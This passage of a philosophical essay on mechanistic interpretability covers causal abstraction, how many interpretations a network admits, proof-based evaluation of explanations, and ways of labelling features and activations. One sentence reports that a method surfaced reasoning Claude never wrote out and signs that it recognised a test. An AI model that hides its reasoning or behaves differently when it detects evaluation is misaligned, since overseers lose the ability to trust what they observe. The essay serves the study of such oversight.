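The errors grow if, for example, the models' outputs differ. A second result gives a lower limit, so very dissimilar activations imply different interpretations unless the errors are large. Both results rely on assumptions about how well the activations reflect the underlying circuits. The upper limit is also uninformative when compression is high, because it is then large even for models with identical activations.

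### What Congruity found

Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm on models whose interpretations they had chosen themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of their six interpretations, four sort the list and then check the result, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, and one of them does so by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts are equal.

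They wrote the six interpretations in a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. For each interpretation, they made 100 models of different sizes, with two to six layers, and trained them to keep that interpretation. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs alone would hardly distinguish them.

Congruity was high between models with the same interpretation and low between models with different ones. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting interpretations but only 0.01 between sorting and counting interpretations. The 0.43 average may include comparisons between models with the same interpretation, in which case the average for different sorting algorithms would be lower.

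This is good evidence that activations can reveal differences between algorithms that give the same answers. But the models weren't independent of the theory, because the training kept each model's interpretation fixed by making interventions on the model match interventions on the original program. So the experiment shows that Congruity agrees with causal abstraction, but it can't show that causal abstraction is the right standard.

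The second experiment used models that other researchers had trained and interpreted. The task was to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of different sizes share another. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences.

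Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. The smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison seem to share an interpretation. If they do, a researcher could study a model with 160 million parameters to learn how one with 2.8 billion does the task. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unusually congruous with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva only speculate about why.

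The result fits the earlier studies, but models in one family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A harder test would compare two models from the same family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 names parts of speech after seeing a few examples with how it predicts the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 across all predictions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, which arguably depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. The overall score is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, even though naming parts of speech and predicting arbitrary words are hardly the same task. Scores therefore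 seem meaningful only in comparison with others from the same experiment.

### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks with the same outputs would count as working the same way under a simpler test, which requires only that *some* pair of matching interpretations fits them, whatever the level of detail. Their proof has three parts, and F and G can illustrate each one on binary inputs.

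First, we can always describe a network as a single step from input to output. At that level, F and G have the same interpretation because they give the same output for every input.

Second, we can always build a larger network that contains both F and G. One with four hidden units could run them side by side and average their outputs. F and G would each count as an abstraction of this network if we ignore the other half. But the proof allows only interventions on the input and the output. If we set F's second hidden unit to 0 in the larger network, the output on (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1, whereas the same change in F alone raises it to 2.

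Third, if each network has at least one idle variable, we can translate all the variables of one into the other and back without losing anything, because a single real number can store several others. For example, we can interleave the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324. If a translation can store a whole network in an idle variable, almost any two networks will look equivalent.

We therefore have to choose which variables an interpretation contains and which alignments we permit. One network can then have several interpretations, at different levels of detail, and networks with different circuits can share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva accept these drawbacks because the alternative is no better than comparing outputs.

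### Networks in place of possible worlds

None of these criteria was designed to settle whether explanation is hyperintensional, so any implications they have for that question must be argued for. The argument here relies on the definitions and on F and G, not on any result that Geiger and colleagues or Sun and Toneva claim.

All the criteria except the first can separate networks that agree on every input in the task. Possible worlds cannot make distinctions this fine for a fixed network F, because every truth about what F computes holds in all of them. The criteria draw these distinctions by varying something other than the possible world. Explanatory faithfulness compares activations across inputs, causal abstraction adds interventions, and interpretive equivalence (Sun and Toneva's criterion) adds other networks.

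They also rule out the absurd explanation that F returns 0 on (1, 1) because seven is prime. For this to be part of an interpretation, some part of F would have to represent whether seven is prime. F's second hidden unit is 1 on (1, 1) but 0 on (1, 0), where seven is still prime. So the unit doesn't represent that fact, and neither does anything else that affects F's output.

But interpretive equivalence has the same form as the possible-worlds theory it improves on. That theory identifies the content of a statement with the set of worlds where the statement is true. Sun and Toneva in effect identify an interpretation with the set of networks that implement it. If two descriptions have the same implementations, their criterion can't distinguish them, just as the possible-worlds theory can't distinguish necessarily equivalent statements.

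For example, we can describe the middle variable of the yes-or-no algorithm as recording either whether exactly one input is on or whether the inputs differ. On binary inputs, the variable has the same values, mechanism and effect on the output under both descriptions, so every network that implements the algorithm under one description also implements it under the other. The less strict criteria can't distinguish the descriptions either, because they depend on values and mechanisms, not on their names.

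We could still let "exactly one input is on" stand for the counting algorithm and "the inputs differ" for the comparing algorithm. The criteria would then distinguish the two phrases, but only because we chose which variables each phrase stands for.

Williamson could welcome this result. If the phrases differ only in how useful people find them, a test for equivalent interpretations shouldn't separate them. A conceptualist will reply that the test leaves out the concepts people use to explain things. She could accept that the two descriptions are equivalent interpretations but deny that they are equivalent explanations. The criteria narrow this disagreement without settling it. If two descriptions have the same implementations, no experiment on a network's activations will detect any remaining difference between them.

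### Overwriting a number that could not have been different

The experiments also raise a puzzle about what it means to intervene on a fixed function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and with any precision. But on input (1, 1), F's second hidden unit must be 1 by arithmetic, so it is unclear what it could mean to say that F would have returned 2 if the unit had been 0.

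We can read this conditional as a counterpossible. But the standard theory counts every counterpossible as true, including the claim that F would have returned 7, so on that theory we learn nothing about F from the conditional. To make the claim about 2 true and the claim about 7 false, we would need a theory that ranks impossible situations by how close they are to reality. It would have to rank a situation where one unit has the wrong value and everything else works normally as closer than one where that unit has the wrong value and the output is 7.

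Many interventions seem to require such a theory. Suppose we run G on (1, 0) but replace the value of its second hidden unit with the value it has on (0, 1). Both hidden units are now 1, which in the comparing algorithm means that x is greater than y and y is greater than x. No input could put G in this state, yet the algorithm and G both still output 2.

The other reading avoids impossibilities. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention on a causal model as producing a new causal model, identical to the old one except that a constant replaces the mechanism of each variable we fix. So when we set F's second unit to 0, we switch to another function, ReLU(x + y) − 2·0. By ordinary arithmetic, this function returns 2 on (1, 1) and not 7. Sun and Toneva also make their variants by altering a component and treating the result as a new model.

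A sceptic about counterpossibles in computability theory can make the same move by replacing an impossible program with an oracle. The move also fits laboratory practice, where a researcher can overwrite a number in a computer's memory. Nothing about this is impossible, but the calculation that the computer then completes is no longer F's.

Switching to a different function is enough to state and test all four criteria, so the use of interventions in interpretability is weak evidence that science needs counterpossibles with informative answers. But the switch leaves a question about explanation, because we wanted to know why F returns 0 and have learned what a different function returns. Most other functions have no bearing on F, so we have to say that this one is relevant because it results from changing one part of F and keeping the rest. A defender of counterpossibles can answer that she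 uses the same rule to decide which impossible situations are closest. The two readings then agree about every experiment but differ over whether its result is about F or about the altered function.

Both readings also assume that we know what F's parts are. On binary inputs, we can also describe F's hidden layer with two values, one that is 1 if at least one input is on and 0 otherwise, and one that is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the first value minus the second. This description loses no information, since the first hidden unit is the sum of the two values and the second hidden unit is the second value.

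On input (1, 1), both answers are 1. If we change the answer to "Are both on?" to 0 and keep the other answer fixed, the output is 1. If we make the same change but keep the first hidden *unit* fixed, as before, the output is 2. The two descriptions agree on everything F actually computes, but they imply different outputs if the signal that both inputs are on had been missing.

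## Whether a network has only one correct interpretation

To replace "it answered 'Paris' because it recognised a question about France" with a mechanistic explanation, we need to know which mechanistic explanation to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has exactly one correct explanation, but their argument from a network's success supports only the claim that a good interpretation is close to the truth. Other researchers have looked for evidence by counting how many interpretations of a single network pass the usual tests.

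### Counting the interpretations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logic gates such as exclusive-or. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The researchers used two methods to count the explanations that passed, matching the two ways people usually look for an interpretation.

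One way to interpret a network starts with finding a circuit, a subset of its neurons and connections that can do the network's task alone. Researchers tested each subset by deleting everything else and running what was left as a network of its own. If it still gave the right answer on all the test data, they counted the circuit as perfect. They then labelled each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They accepted a label if a threshold on the neuron's activation separated the inputs for which the gate outputs 1 from those for which it outputs 0.

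The other way to interpret a network starts with an algorithm. There are 56 ways to build exclusive-or from simpler gates in formulas up to three gates deep. For each algorithm they tested, the researchers looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. They accepted a match between steps and neurons only if it passed every possible interchange intervention, in which activations from one input replace those from another.

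One of the networks computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 perfect circuits, each with about 536 sets of labels on average, which makes roughly 45,500 labelled circuits. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, and both fitted, with 159 acceptable placements in total.

Larger networks had far more interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true numbers of circuits are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

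Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of interpretations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternatives. A chatbot is much larger than these networks but also does many more things, so we can't tell from these two trends how many interpretations it would have.

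The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They made its final layers narrow enough to search completely and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Each could be combined with any circuit that worked for the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has any. This shows that the problem can occur in a larger network, but the narrow layers that made the search possible are unusual.

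### How many of them really disagree

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They say that most of the interpretations they found are incompatible by this standard, but their own examples suggest that many of the conflicts are only apparent.

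For one circuit, they list all 24 sets of labels. These sets give the neurons only six different patterns of 0s and 1s, and otherwise differ only in what they call the gates. Suppose one neuron is on unless both inputs are on, and another is on only when neither input is. A neuron in the next layer is on whenever the first of these is on. We could label it "or", because it is on when at least one of the two earlier neurons is, or we could label it a copy of the first. The two labels disagree only if the first neuron is off and the second is on. No input can produce that combination, because both inputs would have to be on and off at once, so both labels pass the researchers' test. We could try to choose between them by overwriting the two activations with that combination and checking what the next neuron does.

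The six patterns also seem to have a simple source. The neurons appear to have three levels of activation, like the first hidden unit of network F, which counts how many of its inputs are on. This leaves two places to set the threshold between 0 and 1. A description that kept all three levels would cover both.

Similarly, four of the 56 algorithms fitted the same network. One computes "at least one input is on, and not both", and another computes "it is not the case that both are on or neither is". They use the same neurons for the corresponding steps and differ only in whether they describe a neuron as recording that at least one input is on or that neither is. I would call this one interpretation written in two ways.

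Other differences between interpretations are real. In that network, two neurons in the first layer each record whether at least one input is on, and either can fill that role in the algorithm. An interpretation that mentions only one of them may be true, but it is incomplete. So the counts are good evidence that passing the standard tests doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation, but they greatly overstate how many rival explanations a network has.

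Evidence about language models is newer and more limited. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of a model's answer and tested every subset of each group, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. This suggests that an explanation of a high-confidence answer such as "Paris" might have fewer alternatives than an explanation of a low-confidence answer.

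*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a different kind of instability. Researchers find a circuit by running a network on examples of a concept, and other examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. The network may contain both circuits, or the search method may be unreliable.

### What happens if any translation is allowed

Causal abstraction requires a translation from a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. Researchers usually restrict themselves to *linear* translations, such as rotations of the activation space, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we drop the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

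- We could list all the possible inputs one by one, as we could with all finite strings of text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

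The second assumption is false of our toy networks F and G. Each network's hidden layer loses information, so no translation could make that layer fit the other network's algorithm. But the assumption is true of network H, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). H's three hidden units take a different set of values for each binary input. On (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), respectively.

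H seems to count its inputs. We cannot show that it carries out the comparing algorithm instead if that algorithm's two intermediate variables must correspond to separate groups of units. Each variable needs at least two units, and H has only three.

Now suppose that we can translate the activations into new coordinates however we like, as long as the translation is reversible. We can let the first coordinate be how far x exceeds y and the second be how far y exceeds x, and use the third to separate (1, 1) from the other inputs. If we run H on (1, 1) but take the first coordinate from (1, 0), the output should be 1 under the comparing algorithm. This combination of coordinates doesn't belong to any input, so we can decide which activations it stands for. We choose some that make H return 1, such as (3, 0, 1), since 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. We can do the same for every other swap. H will then pass every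 test for comparing, because we chose the translation to produce the right outputs.

Sutter and colleagues describe the translation in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They proved only that it exists, so they also tested whether a computer could learn such translations from examples. They trained a second network to translate and varied its complexity by changing its size.

One experiment used a small network trained on a version of Geiger and colleagues' task with two pairs of shapes. With linear translations, the obvious algorithm fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer. With a complex translation, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

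The researchers then turned to Pythia language models and sentences like the one about John and Mary. They tested an algorithm that uses the order of the names. With a complex translation, it achieved near-perfect scores on untrained models of every size. It also fitted, though less well, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. An untrained model has no method for choosing the right name, so its near-perfect score must come from the complex translation.

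A translation failed when it was tested on sentences with different names from those in its training sentences, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a general relation between the model and the algorithm. In the task with pairs, one algorithm never scored much above 50% with any kind of translation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translating network being too small. So the theorem doesn't mean that researchers can make any algorithm fit in practice.

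Researchers still face what Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. If they allow only linear translations, they may miss information that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any translation, they learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score.

### Three accounts of the same networks

In a dispute about networks that combine rearrangements, researchers found different explanations, and all of them were partly right. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of operation a *group*, and this one is S₅. The networks received two rearrangements, x and y, and scored each of the 120 possible results. The correct result was supposed to get the highest score.

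In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks using *representations*, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. They found that each neuron's weights came from a single *irreducible* representation, one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for x and y and checks the product against each possible answer.

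Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and gave a different explanation, based on *cosets*. The rearrangements that leave the first object where it is form a smaller group inside S₅. Those that move it to the second place form a coset of that group, as do those that move it to the third place, and so on. Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's weights were roughly constant within cosets like these. On their account, a typical neuron is inactive if x and y together move a certain object to a certain place, and otherwise favours the answers that don't move the object there.

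In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the network's ReLU units multiply matrices. The description by Stander and colleagues fitted many possible choices of weights, including some that would make the network give wrong answers.

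The missing piece was a small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. In the main example, there are five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and rearranging the five objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. Each pair of vectors, b and b′, has a neuron. Together, these neurons give a possible answer z the score

−Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)],

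where the sum covers all pairs, ρ gives the matrix for a rearrangement, x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x, and a is a fixed vector. If z is the correct answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything where it was, so the first bracket is just b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector. But the second bracket is then zero, so the largest penalties disappear. This is roughly why the correct answer gets the highest score.

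Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights fit both of the earlier descriptions if and only if they have the form given in the new account. This account also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. A complete circuit for the first needs as few as 25 neurons, compared with at least 100 for the second.

### Judging an explanation by the proofs it allows

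To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues. The idea is that if we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program receives the network's weights and an interpretation, and returns a percentage of inputs on which the network is certain to be right. It works in four steps:

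1. Use the interpretation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Work out how far the idealised network's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
3. Work out the most that the real network's scores could differ from these.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the possible difference in step 3.

A false interpretation can't make the guarantee too high, because the program measures the difference between the idealised network and the real one. If the interpretation is wrong, that difference will usually be large, which makes the guarantee low. Each run of the program amounts to a mathematical proof, and a faster run gives a shorter proof.

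Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects. Trying all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed that the networks were essentially always right. Checking them with a program based on the paper's interpretation took 0.75 seconds. The program could save time because, in the idealised network, the score for answer z on the pair (x, y) depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so checking one pair is enough to check them all. The saving would grow with the size of the group, since the time for trying every pair grows with the cube of that size and the time for the program grows with its square.

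The shorter proof's guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. The researchers found that another 45 networks didn't fit their account. In some of these, the vector a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Without these, the average guarantee rose to 91.7% across the remaining 55 networks. A program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network.

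The weights of all 100 networks matched the descriptions by Chughtai and by Stander. Each of the 55 networks that also fit the newer account therefore has two true descriptions of the same fixed function. One led to an average guarantee of 91.7% and the other to zero. Both descriptions are necessarily true of those weights, so possible worlds can't explain the difference. Human understanding can't explain it either, because a program did the checking. Proof length therefore offers a way to measure explanatory content that doesn't depend on what anyone finds intelligible.

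But this doesn't show that two descriptions with exactly the same implementations can differ in explanatory content. The coset account is less specific, so it fits networks that the newer account doesn't. We can distinguish the two accounts by considering other possible weights, without appealing to hyperintensionality. If we only redescribed one of an algorithm's variables in necessarily equivalent words, the proof could stay the same.

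A guarantee of zero is also weak evidence against an explanation. The program calculates the guarantee using the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better program might have produced a guarantee above zero from the coset account. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence in favour of an explanation. Wu and colleagues contrast this with evidence from interventions. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account by intervening on networks, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the account couldn't fit, the results again favoured the coset account.

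These proofs also show how much computation is required by the proposal to replace human concepts with a full record of a network's arithmetic. Trying every input is equivalent to keeping such a record for each one. It gives a perfect guarantee but requires doing every calculation.

Later researchers have built on both earlier accounts. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying them, and extends the theory to longer sequences and to how irreducible representations emerge during training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also analyses how training produces these representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* covers the special case of modular addition, and describes trained networks in terms of approximate cosets.

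The proofs have been harder to extend. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no pattern add up, because the program has to treat them all as pushing the scores in the worst direction. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that finds features automatically.

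### Restricting, simplifying or accepting

One response to non-uniqueness is to restrict the translations allowed between networks and algorithms. Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of linear translations tracked a model's performance during training more closely than the scores of complex ones, which suggests that the linear scores are more informative. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear translation, although there were examples in smaller networks.

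Linear translations can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that they sometimes link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable the researcher is looking for. In one case, a somewhat more flexible translation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Méloux and colleagues found their many interpretations using very simple translations, so restricting translations wouldn't have helped them much either.

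Another response is to prefer the simplest interpretation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt this will work. In their experiments, simplicity didn't narrow the interpretations to one, and they question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The simplest circuit can also depend on how strict the test is. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines the size of a circuit as the smallest number of components whose activations can be swapped with a success rate above some threshold, so a different threshold can give a different size.

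We would also have to define simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the length of an explanation in two parts: a description of the network's structure, whose length depends only on the model, and an interpretation of its components, whose length depends on the interpreter. Proof length avoids the second part, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a shorter proof tends to give a looser guarantee. The best choice between trying every input and using the account by Wu and colleagues therefore depends on whether we care more about certainty or speed.

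The remaining response is to accept several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues compare networks to classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two describe different underlying things but make identical predictions. Researchers who only want to predict and control a network may not need to choose between interpretations. And if a network contains two working copies of a circuit, we shouldn't want a method that picks only one.

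An experiment could help decide between these responses. Researchers would collect every interpretation of a network that passes the standard tests, then try each one on inputs and interventions not used to select them. They could also include networks in which they had planted one known algorithm, or two copies of it, to check that the method finds what they planted.

If the only interpretations that pass stricter tests differ just in notation, like the two formulas for exclusive-or, then those tests are enough and the network has one interpretation at that level of detail. If the simplest interpretations regularly pass and the others fail, we will have evidence that simpler interpretations are more likely to be correct, and preferring them won't be just a matter of taste. But if several interpretations agree about every intervention and we still can't translate one into another, no experiment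 on the network can show which is correct, and we would have to accept them all.

Complex translations failed on new names, which suggests that better tests will eliminate many candidate interpretations. I doubt that they will always leave only one, because networks contain redundant parts.

If several interpretations remain, someone who wants to replace "it recognised a question about France" with a mechanistic description will have to choose one according to what she wants to know, such as which neurons to edit or how accurate the model is. Keeping the human-concept explanation may not require that choice. It doesn't say how the model recognised the question, so it could be true on every remaining interpretation, just as F and G both check whether exactly one input is on.

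## What is lost when a network's parts are described in words

An interpretation of a language model can have thousands of parts, and a researcher who wants other people to follow it has to describe them. She might label one direction in the model's activation space "cities in France" and another "requests for a fact". Such labels can be wrong or leave things out. Researchers can test for some of these problems by checking how well a person or a program predicts the model's behaviour from the labels alone.

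### How a feature gets its label

The directions that researchers label often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of the model they are studying. Suppose one layer's activations form a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values, f₁ to fₙ, none of them negative. It then rebuilds h as well as it can by multiplying each value by that feature's direction, v₁ to vₙ, and adding up the results. Leaving out a constant that most versions add, the rebuilt list is

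ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ.

Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ). The squared term is the error in the rebuilt list, and the sum of the feature values is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty.

For example, let h be (3, 4), and suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly by giving the first two directions the values 3 and 4, or by giving (0.6, 0.8) the value 5 and the others 0. The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the single feature.

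To label a feature, researchers usually collect the text passages where its value is highest, show them to a language model and ask what they have in common. If the passages mention Lyon, Marseille and Nice, the label might be "cities in France".

Some information is lost before anyone writes a label, because the rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. We can measure the missing share as Σ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ Σ‖h − h̄‖², where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and the sums cover many inputs. A result of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variation in the activations belongs to no feature, so no label describes it. Some popular designs also drop features that are only weakly active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses these designs assumes that features are rarely both weakly active and important.

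### Scoring a label

Researchers can score a label by testing whether it predicts when the feature will be active. They give a second language model the label and some new passages, without the activations, and ask it to guess how active the feature is on each passage.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new passages mention a French city. The feature is active on 40 passages, 30 of which mention a French city. The label "cities in France" is then too broad, because it covers 20 passages on which the feature is inactive. Perhaps the feature responds to French cities only in travel writing. The label is also too narrow, because it misses 10 passages on which the feature is active. Those might mention Geneva or Brussels, where people speak French.

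The label is still right for 970 of the 1,000 passages (97%), but a label that fitted none of them would be right for 960 (96%), because the feature is inactive on those. A useful score therefore has to count false positives and false negatives separately, or compare the predicted strength of the activations with their actual strength.

The other way to score a label is to change the feature's value and test whether the label can be used to predict how the model's output changes. A label can score well on activations and badly on this test. For example, the idle units that we added to network G matched the counting algorithm perfectly but had no effect on the output. In a language model, a feature might be active on the names of French cities and mainly make the next word more likely to be in French. Someone who knew only the label "cities in France" would expect a higher value to produce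 more city names.

Freiesleben asks for both kinds of evidence before we say that part of a network represents a concept. The French-city feature may therefore need two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it does.

### Inaccurate labels and equivalent labels

All the errors so far come from labels that pick out the wrong cases. "Cities in France" is inaccurate because it applies to some passages where the feature is inactive and doesn't apply to some where it is active. We can explain these errors without a theory of hyperintensionality.

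A different kind of loss could occur even when a label applies to exactly the right cases. Suppose a feature is active on all and only the multiples of 9. We could label it "multiples of 9" or "numbers whose decimal digits add up to a multiple of 9". The two labels apply to the same numbers in every possible circumstance, so they are equally accurate. If one label loses something that the other keeps, explanation must be hyperintensional.

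Swapping necessarily equivalent labels for a feature can change its score, just as swapping necessarily equivalent statements can change what it is true to say that Ann believes. But the change in score comes from the limits of the model doing the scoring, so it doesn't show that something is lost. A language model that is bad at long division may struggle to say whether 48,663 is a multiple of 9, but find it easy to add the digits and get 27. It would then predict the feature's activations better from the label about digits than from the label about multiples of 9. A scorer that could always work out which numbers a label covers would give both labels the same score.

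The label about digits might also suggest how the network works. If the network adds the digits, some part of it should hold the sum, and researchers can look for that part and alter it. This would test the claim that the network adds digits, which isn't equivalent to the claim that it divides by 9. An experiment can distinguish between the two phrases once each stands for a different computation, as with counting and comparing in F and G.

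Tests of labels detect inaccuracy, including inaccuracy about what a feature does, but they can't detect a loss that remains when two labels agree about every case and every intervention. Equal scores also don't show that two labels are necessarily equivalent, because researchers can test only some of the possible inputs. "Cities in France" and "cities in the country whose capital is Paris" would fit almost all the same passages, but the second would no longer describe French cities if France moved its capital.

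### Turning activations into text

A feature's label stays the same whatever the model is reading. Some newer methods instead describe the model's activations at a particular moment. Anthropic published one such method on 7 May 2026, according to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), an article written by an AI model. Anthropic's researchers reportedly used it to find reasoning that Claude never wrote out and signs that Claude had recognised a test.

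An autoencoder converts data into another form and then rebuilds the data from it. That form is a list of feature values in a sparse autoencoder and ordinary text in a natural language autoencoder. We could therefore measure how much a description leaves out with the same ratio as before, with ĥ now rebuilt from the text.

Even if the activations can be rebuilt from the text with little error, people may not be able to learn what they contain by reading it, because programs trained together can develop a private code. The program that writes the descriptions might use "vixen" for one activation and "female fox" for another, and the program that rebuilds the activations could learn to treat the two differently, although a reader would take them to mean the same thing. Researchers could check for this by having a third program paraphrase each description before the activations are rebuilt.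 If the error rises sharply, some of the information was in the choice of words and not in their meaning. Philosophers use substitution tests of this kind, but here the result would be evidence about the code, not about whether explanation is hyperintensional.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a different method, the Jacobian lens or *J-lens*, to find words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it ever says them. They work out how much a slight change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They then average the result over many positions in 1,000 pieces of text. In symbols, the lens for a layer ℓ is

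J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ and h_final are the activations at that layer and the final one, and E is the average. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the steps by which the model normally scores possible next words, gives a ranked list of words.

The average matters because an activation can make a word more likely in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. Gurnee and colleagues want to identify the words that the activation would tend to produce across many contexts.

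In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting. The sentence didn't mention fruit, but "orange" was at the top of the lens's list at several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared at some layers and "seven" at later ones. These lists are short descriptions of steps that the output doesn't show.

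The researchers also checked that the words identify causes and not just correlations. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. In one case, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they removed the part of the activations along the direction for "Soccer" and added an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

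### How much the words leave out

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activations their words can account for. They use the term *J-space* for the part that a small number of J-lens directions can reproduce. Usually about 25 directions are active at once in the layers where the method works best. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would account for.

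The J-space contains what the model is ready to put into words, but researchers can often describe the other 90% of the model too. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with sparse autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction of the features had directions aligned with it. Most of the others tracked syntax and other routine details of the text, which linguists have words for.

Variation is also a poor measure of importance. The researchers recorded the activations for individual concepts by prompting the model to describe each one and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The part of each result inside the J-space typically held only 6–7% of the variation. The researchers then repeated the swapping experiment with changes of equal size. Swapping the parts inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared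 with 5% for the parts outside it. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on words, and the model has to answer the test with a word. The experiments on other tasks are more informative. Removing the strongest J-lens directions made the model less accurate on questions that required several steps of reasoning, with accuracy falling to nearly zero in the most extreme version. The model also became much worse at translation, summaries and analogies. But it could still judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and predict most ordinary text almost as well as before.

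So a description that used only the words from the lens would cover much of what the model needs for flexible reasoning but miss much of what it needs to read and write fluently. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the processing behind this fluency to the brain activity that adjusts a reader's posture without her noticing.

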